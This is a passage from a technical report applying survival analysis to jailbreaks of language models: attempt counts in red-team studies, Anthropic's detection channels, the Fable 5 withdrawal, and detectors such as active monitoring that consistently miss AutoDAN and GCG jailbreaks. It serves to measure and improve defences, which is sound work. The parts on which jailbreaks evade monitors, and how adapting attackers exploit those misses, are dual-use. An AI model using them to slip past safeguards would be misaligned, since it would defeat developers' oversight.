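| Dated patch before exploitation | 307 |
| Dated patch after exploitation | 59 |

For the 59 in the last row, the median time from exploitation to patch is 7.6 days, and the middle half took between 3.8 and 22.4 days. The patch came within a week for 27 and within 30 days for 49. The longest took 489 days.

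The 59 include only vulnerabilities with a patch dated after their exploitation. The 3,166 without a dated patch have no closed interval, so they can't affect the median, however long they have been open. An earlier study by Householder and colleagues, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, has the same limitation. It reported a median time to the publication of exploit code of two days and a mean of 91, but both figures cover only the 4 percent of vulnerabilities in the study (3,164 of 75,807) that had public exploit code.

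Treating the open intervals as right-censored, the usual remedy, would not work here. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that a missing patch record doesn't establish that no patch exists. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities without a dated patch have a reference tagged as a patch but with no date. Those fixes may have come after exploitation began or long before it, and right-censoring would wrongly treat the vulnerabilities as still open.

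We can infer little about the other vulnerabilities from the 59. Excluding the batch days, another 2,260 have an exploitation date but no dated patch, which brings the total to 2,319. If all 2,260 were patched within 30 days of exploitation, the share still unpatched after 30 days would be 10 in 2,319, or 0.4 percent. If none were, it would be 98 percent.

Many of the dates are also only approximate. For 50 of the 59 vulnerabilities, the exploitation date is the day a catalog listed the vulnerability. Attacks had started by then, perhaps much earlier, so the interval is too short. For 42 of them, the patch date is the day Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, released its fix. The original programmers may have published theirs earlier, which would make the interval too long. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true exposure, and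 that it mostly measures the time from a catalog listing to a distributor's fix.

The median also changed a lot as they corrected the records. In a first run, one data source had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, which affected 40 percent of all exploitation dates. Correcting that error alone lowered the median from 39.5 days to 10.6. They could find such mistakes because their tool stores the source of every date. They ask publishers to release the missing dates, above all the day someone first observed an attack (separately from the day a catalog listed it) and the day the original fix came out.

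A public record of jailbreak fixes, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would have the same problem from the start. Suppose two developers each receive ten reports. The first fixes four in three days and ignores the other six. The second fixes the same four in three days and the other six in 60. The median time-to-fix among fixed reports is three days for the first developer and 60 for the second. If the record also listed open reports, the first developer's survival curve would level off at 0.6 and have no median.

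## Survival analyses that count attempts instead of days

Several recent papers apply the Kaplan–Meier estimator and related methods to attacks on language models. Their survival curves show how many attempts a model resists before one succeeds. A jailbreak's lifetime can begin no earlier than that first success, so these papers do not supply the missing lifetimes.

### Sixty requests, ten attempts each

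In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) took 60 harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench, 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol sent each request, word for word, up to ten times to each of three small models that run on a laptop. A larger model judged the replies, and a run ended at the first reply that complied fully or gave usable steps.

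| Model | Requests that succeeded | S(5) | S(10) | Reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 attempts |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 attempts |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 attempts |

Here S(t) is the share of requests that have not succeeded after t attempts. No run stopped early without a success, so the Kaplan–Meier curve equals that share. For Phi-3, S(10) is 29/60.

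Topol compared the models with the log-rank test, which checks the number of successes at each attempt against the number expected if two models had the same hazard. Phi-3 differed significantly from both Llama and Qwen (p < 0.0001), but Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.48). The gap was widest on misinformation, where 16 of 20 requests succeeded against Phi-3, 1 against Llama and 3 against Qwen.

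Phi-3's average hazard fell from 10.7 percent per attempt over the first five attempts, when 26 requests succeeded, to 3.1 percent over the next five, when five more did. Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests resetting the conversation during it. But the protocol appears to open a new conversation for every attempt. If so, earlier attempts can't affect later ones, and each request's chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. The hazard would then fall only because the easy requests succeed first, as in the earlier mixture of easily detected and hard-to-detect jailbreaks.

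Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge agreed with human labels on 76.5 percent of 749 replies. If it mistook even 1 percent of harmless replies for jailbreaks, about six of 60 requests that never produced a jailbreak would count as successes within ten attempts, as many as Llama's total. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests succeeded 100 percent of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, and 50 percent when a language model graded the answers.

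### Medians of the successes alone

The reported medians have the same error as the detected-only sample. Phi-3's survival curve is at 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten, so its median lies between six and ten attempts. The reported median of two seems to be calculated from only the 31 requests that succeeded. Llama and Qwen have no median, because at least 90 percent of their requests never succeeded.

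*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with online business software, reports an average of 1.67 attempts to first success and a median of one, but only for the 1,017 attacks that succeeded. If all eight models faced all 215 scenarios, there were 1,720 runs, and 703 of them failed all five attempts. Only 48 percent of all runs had succeeded after two attempts, so the median with failures included is three. The average number of attempts made was about 3.0. Experimenters have their failed runs on file, so they can make this correction in minutes.

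### Cox regression

A survival curve describes one group at a time. To estimate how several characteristics (covariates) affect survival together, analysts often use the model that David Cox published in 1972:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. A one-unit increase in the covariate x multiplies the hazard by exp(β), the hazard ratio, at every age. If x is 1 for heavily used jailbreaks and 0 for the rest, a hazard ratio of 3 means heavily used jailbreaks end at three times the rate of others of the same age.

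Cox's method estimates β without estimating h₀(t). At each ending, it asks how likely it was that this particular jailbreak ended, given that one of those still under observation did. The baseline hazard is the same for all of them and cancels. Suppose an analyst follows two heavily used and two lightly used jailbreaks and writes θ for the hazard ratio:

| Day | Which one ended | Under observation just before | Factor |
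|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Heavily used | 2 heavy, 2 light | θ/(2θ + 2) |
| 20 | Lightly used | 1 heavy, 2 light | 1/(θ + 2) |
| 30 | Heavily used | 1 heavy, 1 light | θ/(θ + 1) |

The fourth jailbreak is still working on day 40. The product of the factors is largest when θ² − θ − 4 = 0, which gives a hazard ratio of θ = 2.56. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the observed order is only 1.4 times as probable with this ratio as with no effect. By a standard formula, a study would need to observe about 65 endings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled hazard when half the jailbreaks are heavily used.

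Only the order of the endings matters, so moving the third ending from day 30 to day 39 would leave θ unchanged. This helps little when dates are missing, because if we know only that two lifetimes lie in overlapping intervals, we don't know which is shorter.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used Cox regression to compare languages, measuring time in strategies tried. An automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts (four wordings of each of 44 harmful tasks). Each task had its own baseline hazard, so a task that was easy in every language could not distort the comparison. For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95 percent intervals for the hazard ratio relative to English were above 1 for French, Ukrainian and Urdu. For Qwen3-Next, they were below 1 for Hindi and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu). For GPT-5.1, no language differed clearly from English.

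The conversation records suggest that Qwen often went along with the task in those languages but used the non-English tools badly, so the attack did not count as a success. Its low ratios therefore don't show that it was safer, because the hazard in these experiments depends on both a model's willingness to comply and its ability to complete the task.

When time is measured in whole steps, logistic regression works much like Cox's model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each of 20 steps. A developer that reviews its logs weekly could fit the same model with weeks as the steps.

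### Accelerated failure time

An accelerated-failure-time model applies the covariate to the lifetime instead of the hazard:

log T = μ + θx + σε,

where ε is random variation, σ sets its size, and θ is now a coefficient. A one-unit increase in x multiplies every lifetime by exp(θ), the acceleration factor. With a factor of 0.5, the median halves, and so does the time by which 90 percent have ended.

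The two models are equivalent if lifetimes follow a Weibull curve. Halving the lifetimes then multiplies the hazard by 2 raised to the power of the shape parameter. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard and 8.6 for the shape of 3.1 fitted to the eleven prompt families. A hazard ratio therefore gives little information about days gained or lost unless the shape is known.

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) compared the two approaches on 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models. Each conversation began with an exam-style question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight follow-up messages then disputed the answer, for example by claiming expertise or majority support. The event was the model's first wrong answer, which is not a jailbreak in the sense used for lifetimes.

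They also fitted random survival forests, which average many decision trees and assume no formula. The best accelerated-failure-time models ranked pairs of conversations by risk correctly 87.4 percent of the time, against 86.8 percent for the better Cox model and 84.5 percent for the forest. The predicted probabilities differed more, with an average squared error of about 0.18 for the accelerated-failure-time models and 0.34 for Cox. Cox's model requires each variable to multiply the hazard by a constant factor, and a test showed that sudden changes in the user's wording did not do so.

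In both models, sudden changes brought failure sooner. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7 and the acceleration factor about 0.15. The total change accumulated over a conversation was protective in both models, with acceleration factors between 1.4 and 2.6. That result needs caution because the total grows with every turn and the accelerated-failure-time model uses one summary per conversation. If the summary runs to the end of the conversation, long conversations have high totals because they are long. The paper also describes its high-risk group as the quarter with the most accumulated change, which contradicts the protective effect.

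### Covariates for jailbreak lifetimes

An analyst of jailbreak lifetimes could make the same mistake when measuring use. If use exposes a jailbreak, as *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues, its hazard should rise with the number of requests. But a jailbreak that has lasted a year has usually received more requests in total than one that lasted a week, so the total would look protective. The covariate should be the current rate, such as requests per day over the past week, updated as it changes. In the earlier invented example, the hazard at 40 requests a day is 7.3 times the hazard at two.

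The model under attack is another natural covariate. An analyst can give each technique its own baseline hazard, as Talokar and colleagues did for tasks, and estimate how much faster the same technique ends on one developer's model than on another's.

The detection channel (a classifier, a user's complaint or a bounty report) is harder to include because it is known only after a jailbreak is detected, so undetected jailbreaks have no value to enter. The analyst can instead record which channels were open at the time, for example whether a classifier screened that product or a bounty program accepted reports on it.

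Accelerated-failure-time models suit such records better than Cox's original method because they give a formula for S(t), so each interval-censored lifetime can enter the likelihood with its own covariates. However, they require assuming a shape for the lifetime distribution.

### A guaranteed minimum number of replies

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count the replies a model generates to one prompt until the first unsafe one. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, ten replies will almost certainly all be safe. They therefore aim to set a lower bound on this count for each prompt, so that for 90 percent of new prompts the model gives no unsafe reply before the bound.

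A trained model predicts a bound for every prompt. The researchers then test these predictions on other prompts and raise or lower them all until the estimated share of prompts that fail before reaching their bound is at most 10 percent. Testing a bound of 400 means generating up to 400 replies, so they test only a random share of the prompts with high bounds and weight the tested ones more heavily.

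Suppose 500 prompts have a bound of 25 replies and 500 have a bound of 400. The researchers test all of the first group and a quarter of the second, and give each prompt in that quarter a weight of 4. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the 125 tested in the second fail too early, the estimated share of early failures is (30 + 10 × 4)/1,000 = 7 percent, and the bounds can rise a little. The test needs at most 62,500 replies, compared with 212,500 if the researchers tested every prompt.

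The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and 99,442 sentences to complete, and generated about 30 million replies. A classifier labelled toxic completions as unsafe. The method's coverage stayed close to 90 percent at every budget tested, while a simpler way of allocating the replies gave invalid bounds at small budgets. The guarantee holds on average over all prompts, so it doesn't apply to a group selected because its bounds are high. It also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and attackers have good reason to send different ones.

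### A clock without missing dates

The start is known in all of these experiments because counting begins at the first attempt. Every run is recorded, including those in which no jailbreak succeeded, so the data are truncated only if the analyst drops those runs.

The experimenter also decides when to stop. A fixed limit of ten attempts doesn't depend on how close a request was to succeeding, so censoring is independent by design. Davidov and colleagues set each prompt's limit before generating any replies, and they warn that adjusting it in response to the replies would invalidate the result. Attackers who move to a private channel make that kind of adjustment.

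An attempt has no fixed length in days. Ten attempts may take a script one minute or a cautious person a month. Converting attempts to days requires the number of attempts per day, which a developer might estimate from its logs.

With that number, the experiments could help to date first use. Suppose each attempt on a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular jailbreak, and people make 230 attempts a day. The chance of a first success is then about 0.023 per day, so the probability of a start date halves for every 30 days it falls after release. This is one of the patterns tried earlier on the invented JailbreakChat record. Attempt counts could therefore supply the weights w(s) that the archived copies could not, provided that real attackers succeed about as often as those in the experiment.

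These experiments don't measure how long a jailbreak goes unnoticed after it first works, because each run stops at the first success and the researcher sees that success at once. Two jailbreaks that each work on the second attempt have the same record, even if one would last a day in real use and the other a year.

Resistance might still affect lifetimes indirectly. A user who wants two useful answers a day sends two requests if the jailbreak always works, and 40 if it works once in 20 tries. If failed attempts expose a jailbreak as much as successful ones, the developer would tend to detect less reliable jailbreaks sooner. Testing this would require detection dates as well as attempt counts.

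### Calendar time in 2026

No study published in 2026 appears to measure the calendar time from a jailbreak's first use to its detection or patch. The nearest work concerns software. A review of AI in vulnerability research, also titled *SoK*, examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reported flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each one. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians include only fixed cases and exclude any time attackers knew of a flaw before it was reported.

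*Whisper Leak* (2025) does give dates for language model providers. It describes a side-channel attack, which extracts information from indirect signals and is not a jailbreak. The researchers who found the flaw notified 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Only the months are known, so each August fix took between 32 and 91 days.

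If those four were the only fixes by November, 24 of the 28 providers (86 percent) had left the flaw open for at least four months, and the survival curve has no median. Some providers had declined to fix it, and outside evidence like this justifies treating part of a curve's flat end as permanent.

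## A developer's detection records and the several ways a jailbreak can end

Developers could look up many of the dates that outsiders have to estimate. Anthropic's published safeguards show which of these dates a developer can collect, but the case of its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 shows how few become public.

### How Anthropic learns of a jailbreak

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes three channels for finding jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 that get past the classifiers screening requests and answers as they arrive:

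| Channel | What it brings in | Dates it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Offline monitoring | Conversations that slower, more accurate classifiers flag afterwards | First use, as far back as the stored conversations go |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers' reports of universal jailbreaks | The day of the report and the researcher's own first use |
| Threat intelligence | Jailbreaks that hired firms find on public forums and black markets | First sighting, which may come long after first use |

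Monitoring is most likely to find jailbreaks that people use heavily, while a bounty can bring in jailbreaks that nobody has yet misused. If a developer doubles its bounty, researchers will probably report more jailbreaks soon after finding them. The median time to detection would then fall even if monitoring were no faster.

Once Anthropic knows of a jailbreak, it aims to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks". According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adjusting the existing classifiers often takes 1 to 10 days, while an attack that calls for a new kind of defence takes weeks to months. In the quicker procedure, a language model writes many variations on the reported jailbreak, and Anthropic trains a new classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, but deploying the classifier can take days. When Anthropic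 tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack tests, training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of the second half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent.

All these response times start when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak. If a jailbreak goes unnoticed for 60 days and the patch takes another 10, halving the response time shortens the jailbreak's lifetime only from 70 days to 65.

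One figure in the safeguards report covers both stages. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in 5 to 10, or less. Suppose that such jailbreaks appear at random, one every m days on average, and that each works for L days on average. The share of days on which at least one works is then

1 − exp(−L/m).

A share of 10 percent requires m to be 9.5 times L. Jailbreaks that last one day and appear every 9.5 days meet that condition, as do those that last 30 days and appear every 285 days. The figure is therefore little help in estimating lifetimes without a count of jailbreaks. It is also a forecast, and it leaves out any period when people use a jailbreak privately.

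### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. The dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

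| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 11 June, night | Amazon tells US officials about the jailbreak | Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the model down | Axios, from a source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring foreign nationals from the model | Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |
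| 30 June | The government lifts the order | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | Anthropic |

This list lacks the three dates that a survival analysis needs. Neither company has given the day Amazon's researchers first used the technique, though it must fall between 9 and 11 June if they used it on the released model. Anthropic hasn't given the day it learned of the technique either, but its 12 June statement describes a demonstration it had already reviewed, so the time from first use to detection was at most three days.

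Anthropic also hasn't said when it finished the new classifier, which it reports blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Without that date, outsiders can't check whether the fix met the target of 1 to 10 days. Fable 5 returned 19 days after it was withdrawn, but that also depended on the government.

A short time to detection in this case is weak evidence of how long an attacker's jailbreak would last, because Amazon reported what it found and an attacker would not. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the government's request.

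People also disagree about whether the technique was a jailbreak. Anthropic calls it a borderline case. The company had set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the technique elicited behaviour inside that margin. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. If she is right, other customers may have made similar requests on the first day, before Amazon did.

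The end of access, by contrast, has an unusually precise date. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:57 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59. Just over a minute separated the two results, compared with a window of 146 days in the tests on GPT-3.5. These times apply to Willison's account, and other users may have lost access a little earlier or later.

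The withdrawal also affects estimates of misuse, which should count only the days on which the model was available. The public could use it only from 9 to 12 June, so at the first section's assumed rate of 20 harmful requests a day, the ceiling on misuse is 80 requests. Counting all 22 days from release to the return with the new classifier would raise the ceiling to 440.

### What the other disclosures leave out

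Anthropic wrote on 12 June that it had received reports of other potential jailbreaks of Fable 5, all either benign or minor. It did not give their number or dates. The one case with a timeline is public because a government acted on it, so it can't be treated as representative of the rest. Even a list giving only the date of each report and whether the jailbreak had been patched by a fixed day would allow a survival curve from report to patch.

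A later Anthropic post proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. None of the four scores includes a date or a duration. Severity can change while the jailbreak stays the same. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that finds a famous software flaw scores high in 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and zero today, when every scanner can.

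CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* reports that OpenAI fixed an ordinary software flaw in its public help forum within about 14 hours of hearing about it. This response time, which OpenAI published, is also measured only from the report. OpenAI has introduced a framework for reporting incidents in which its own models misbehave, according to Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, but these are not jailbreaks by users.

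### Competing events

Fable 5 went offline before Anthropic had patched the reported technique. A jailbreak can end when its model is retired, as well as through a deliberate patch or one of the accidental patches described in the first section. It can also end when the developer decides to allow what the jailbreak was for. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that the newer model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, so a technique that only got Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities has no purpose on Fable 5.1.

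These are competing events for an analyst who measures the time to detection, because once one has happened, the developer can no longer detect the jailbreak in use. An analyst who treats them as right-censoring and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator answers a different question from the one most readers have in mind.

Suppose that in each month every working jailbreak faces a hazard of 0.1 for detection and the same hazard for the retirement of its model. The total hazard is 0.2, so the share that neither event has ended after 12 months is exp(−0.2 × 12) = 0.09. Detection accounts for half the hazard and therefore for half of the endings:

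0.1/0.2 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.45.

Treating retirement as censoring removes it from the calculation and leaves 1 − exp(−0.1 × 12) = 0.70. Both numbers are correct answers, but to different questions:

| Question | Answer at 12 months |
|---|---|
| What share of jailbreaks does the developer detect? | 45% |
| What share would it detect if it never retired a model? | 70% |
| What share has ended, by detection or retirement? | 91% |

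The shortcut gives 70 percent for retirement as well, and the two shares would then add up to 140 percent of the jailbreaks.

The 45 percent is a cumulative incidence, the probability that a particular event has happened by time t and that no other event came first. With h_D(u) for the hazard of detection and S(u) for the share of jailbreaks that nothing has yet ended,

F_D(t) = ∫ S(u) × h_D(u) du, with the integral running from 0 to t.

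A jailbreak can be detected at time u only if it has survived every kind of ending until then, which is why S(u) is in the formula. Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published the matching estimator in 1978. On each day tᵢ with a detection, it multiplies the Kaplan–Meier curve for all endings together, just before that day, by the share of working jailbreaks detected that day:

F_D(t) = Σ S(just before tᵢ) × dᵢ/nᵢ, over all tᵢ ≤ t.

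In a worked example with ten invented jailbreaks, one was no longer observed after day 45, and two were still working and undetected when the records closed on day 120.

| Day | Event | Working just before | S just before | Added to "detected" | Added to "ended otherwise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Detection | 10 | 1.000 | 0.100 | |
| 20 | Detection | 9 | 0.900 | 0.100 | |
| 30 | Model retired | 8 | 0.800 | | 0.100 |
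| 60 | Detection | 6 | 0.700 | 0.117 | |
| 75 | Unrelated update blocks it | 5 | 0.583 | | 0.117 |
| 90 | Model retired | 4 | 0.467 | | 0.117 |
| 110 | Detection | 3 | 0.350 | 0.117 | |
| Total | | | | 0.433 | 0.333 |

The remaining 23.3 percent of jailbreaks still work. Treating the update and the two retirements as censoring would raise the detected share from 43 to 56 percent.

The cumulative incidence of detection gives the share of jailbreaks a developer will catch. It's a poor measure of the monitors, though, because it also depends on how fast the developer replaces its models. If the hazard of retirement doubled to 0.2 a month, the share detected after a year would fall from 45 to 32 percent, even with the monitors working exactly as before. To compare two developers' monitoring, an analyst should compare their hazards of detection. In this example, that hazard is 0.1 a month at both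 retirement rates.

The ceiling on misuse doesn't depend on why a jailbreak ended. If a patch follows detection immediately, the average working life in the example is 1/0.2 = 5 months, while an analyst who ignored retirement would estimate 10 months. But retirement ends a jailbreak only on the retired model, so an analyst who follows the technique should not count retirement as an ending if the technique also works on the successor.

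The 70 percent figure also assumes independent censoring, which the 45 percent figure does not. That assumption fails if the jailbreaks cause the withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5.

### Detectors that miss the same jailbreak

A jailbreak's hazard of detection depends on the developer's detectors, and *JailbreaksOverTime* measured how a detector's performance changed over time. The study trained the detector on the first month of its 2023 data, built partly from archived copies of JailbreakChat, and ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreak requests the detector missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. A jailbreak that first appeared in December therefore had a lower chance of detection per request than one from March.

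Retraining the detector every week on its own past decisions reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed to 0.3 percent, at a setting that wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The retraining schedule limits how precisely a jailbreak's lifetime can be measured. If one week's version misses a jailbreak and the next week's version catches it, an analyst who knows only which version caught it can date detection to the week at best. In the last month of data, monthly retraining caught as many jailbreaks as weekly retraining, so a developer might reasonably choose the cheaper monthly schedule. Detection could then be dated only to within a month.

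Retraining on the detector's own decisions is also risky, because if the detector mistakes a jailbreak for a harmless request, the next version learns from it as a harmless example. The researchers found that this did little damage when people had labelled the first month of data. When people had labelled only the first week, the retrained detector caught 97.5 percent of jailbreak requests, compared with 98.0 percent for a detector that was never retrained.

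The researchers built a second detector, called active monitoring, which looks for harmful replies, extracts the suspected jailbreak and tries it with ten other harmful questions. It can miss a jailbreak if the tool that checks replies makes a mistake or if the user's question was mild. The researchers argue that a widely used jailbreak will still be caught soon, because some later use will probably involve neither problem.

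This holds if each request is an independent chance of detection, but not if the detector misses the jailbreak for the same reason every time. The researchers tested both detectors on prompts from two automated attack methods, AutoDAN and GCG, which were absent from the training data. Based on the share of successful attacks each detector missed, the next table shows how many jailbreaks would go unnoticed after 20 successful requests under each assumption.

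| Detector and attack | Missed per request | Unnoticed after 20 requests, if each is a fresh chance | Unnoticed after 20 requests, if the same jailbreaks are always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector, AutoDAN | 90% | 12% | 90% |
| Retrained detector, GCG | 86% | 5% | 86% |
| Active monitoring, AutoDAN | 49% | Almost none | 49% |
| Active monitoring, GCG | 21% | Almost none | 21% |

The truth is probably in between, and two findings in the paper support the last column. First, the researchers trace the active monitor's remaining misses to its failure to separate the jailbreak from the question when part of the text is nonsense. This is a property of the jailbreak, so a new question wouldn't help much. Second, the two detectors tend to miss the same requests. Active monitoring misses 4.1 percent of the successful jailbreak requests in the whole dataset, but 25 percent of those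 that the retrained detector had already missed, about six times the rate.

The paper doesn't report the misses for each jailbreak, although the test could supply them. The researchers paired each of 32 AutoDAN and 24 GCG jailbreaks with 50 harmful questions. If the detector caught about half of the 50 requests for every AutoDAN jailbreak, the claim would hold. If it caught nearly all the requests for 16 of them and none for the other 16, the claim would fail for those it never caught. The jailbreaks would then be a mixture of easy and hard cases, like the one in the section on half-lives, and more traffic would not speed up the detection of the hard ones.

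The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Attackers who adapted would keep using the jailbreaks it misses, and these would make up a growing share of actual misuse.

A classifier can also flag a jailbreak request without the developer learning of the jailbreak. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a service with a million harmless requests a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. If the classifier blocks the requests it flags and nobody reads the log, it has patched the jailbreak without anyone detecting it.

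### A minimal record

Six entries per jailbreak would be enough for the methods described so far. The list is a proposal, not an existing standard. The last column gives the entries for the technique reported on Fable 5, as far as public sources allow.

| Entry | What to record | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Window for first use | Earliest and latest possible date | 9 to 11 June |
| Last check that missed it | Latest detector version or review that failed to flag it | Not public |
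| Detection | Day on which an employee confirmed it | By 12 June |
| Patch | Day the fix went live, or the event that ended the jailbreak instead | Withdrawal on 12 June, return with the fix on 1 July |
| Channel | Monitoring, bounty, threat intelligence or other | Amazon's report to the government |
| Model version | Model and classifier version | Fable 5 as released |

Developers are more likely to leave out the last check that missed the jailbreak than any other entry, because it records a failure. Suppose people first used a jailbreak between 1 and 10 April, and the detector version of 1 May was the first to catch it. Without a record of earlier checks, the lifetime to detection could be anything up to 30 days. If the developer also knows that the 24 April version missed it, the lifetime is between 14 and 30 days. A developer that keeps its old detector versions can fill in the missing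 entry later by running each of them on the jailbreak.

The patch entry should also allow for a patched jailbreak working again. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update of 7 August that diverted about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The update was meant to stop blocking harmless questions, but loosening a classifier could also reopen a jailbreak that the stricter version had stopped, and its record would then need a second start date.

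The window for first use depends on how long the developer keeps its logs. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable 5, partly so that it could investigate jailbreaks. If the logs go back only 30 days and lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 90 days, 72 percent of jailbreaks will be older than the logs when the developer finds them. For these, the developer knows only that first use fell between the model's release and the start of the logs. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets eligible customers choose zero retention until it introduces a system that stores the data on infrastructure they control. That protects their privacy, but a jailbreak used only on such accounts would have no logged first use.

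### Test jailbreaks with a known start

Even a complete set of these records would contain only detected jailbreaks, and the section on zero-day exploits showed how little we can learn about the rest from such a list. A developer could run a test to create undetected cases with known start dates. Its red team, which attacks the company's own model, would start using working jailbreaks on recorded dates without telling the people who run the monitors. The jailbreaks still unnoticed at the end of the test would be ordinary right-censored records.

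Anthropic plans something close to this. Its 2025 safeguards report says the company will run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty to see how well they identify users who get past the defences. Extending that test to measure jailbreak lifetimes, as described here, is a proposal.

Suppose the red team starts 20 jailbreaks and follows each for up to 60 days. The monitors find 12 of them, after 25 days on average, and miss the other 8. The total time under observation is 12 × 25 + 8 × 60 = 780 days. Assuming a constant hazard, dividing by the 12 detections gives a mean lifetime of 65 days, compared with 25 days if only the detected cases are counted. The approximate 95 percent interval for the 65-day estimate is 37 to 114 days.

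The test would also help estimate how many real jailbreaks the developer has missed. If the developer finds 60 percent of the test cases within 60 days, and its files contain 30 real jailbreaks that it found that quickly, then about 30/0.6 = 50 real jailbreaks were in use and 20 escaped notice for at least 60 days. With only 20 test cases, the 95 percent interval for the detected share runs from 36 to 81 percent, so the number that escaped could be from 7 to 53.

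The red team should also try each test jailbreak with many different harmful questions. If the monitors flag only some of the requests, wider use leads to detection. If some jailbreaks pass with every question, the monitors consistently miss them, a pattern that the pooled percentages in *JailbreaksOverTime* hide. The red team should vary the number of requests per day too, since a real jailbreak may go unnoticed because it is used sparingly.

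Finding enough jailbreaks would be expensive. In Anthropic's public challenge on an earlier classifier, 339 people got an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. At that rate, finding twenty universal jailbreaks would take 1,000 hours of skilled work and would cost $520,000 at the bounty's top price of $26,000 each.

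Leaving the jailbreaks unpatched for 60 days on a public model would also be dangerous, because someone else might find them. Anthropic already exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers. A developer could give test accounts a similar exemption, so that the jailbreaks worked only on those accounts while the offline monitors examined the traffic as usual. This would test the monitors but not the real-time classifiers.

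A developer's own red team probably thinks of the same techniques as the people who train its detectors, so the detectors would find the red team's test jailbreaks sooner than an attacker's, and the estimated lifetimes would be too short. Buying some of the test jailbreaks from outside researchers would reduce this bias, but the tests would still miss techniques that attackers keep to themselves.
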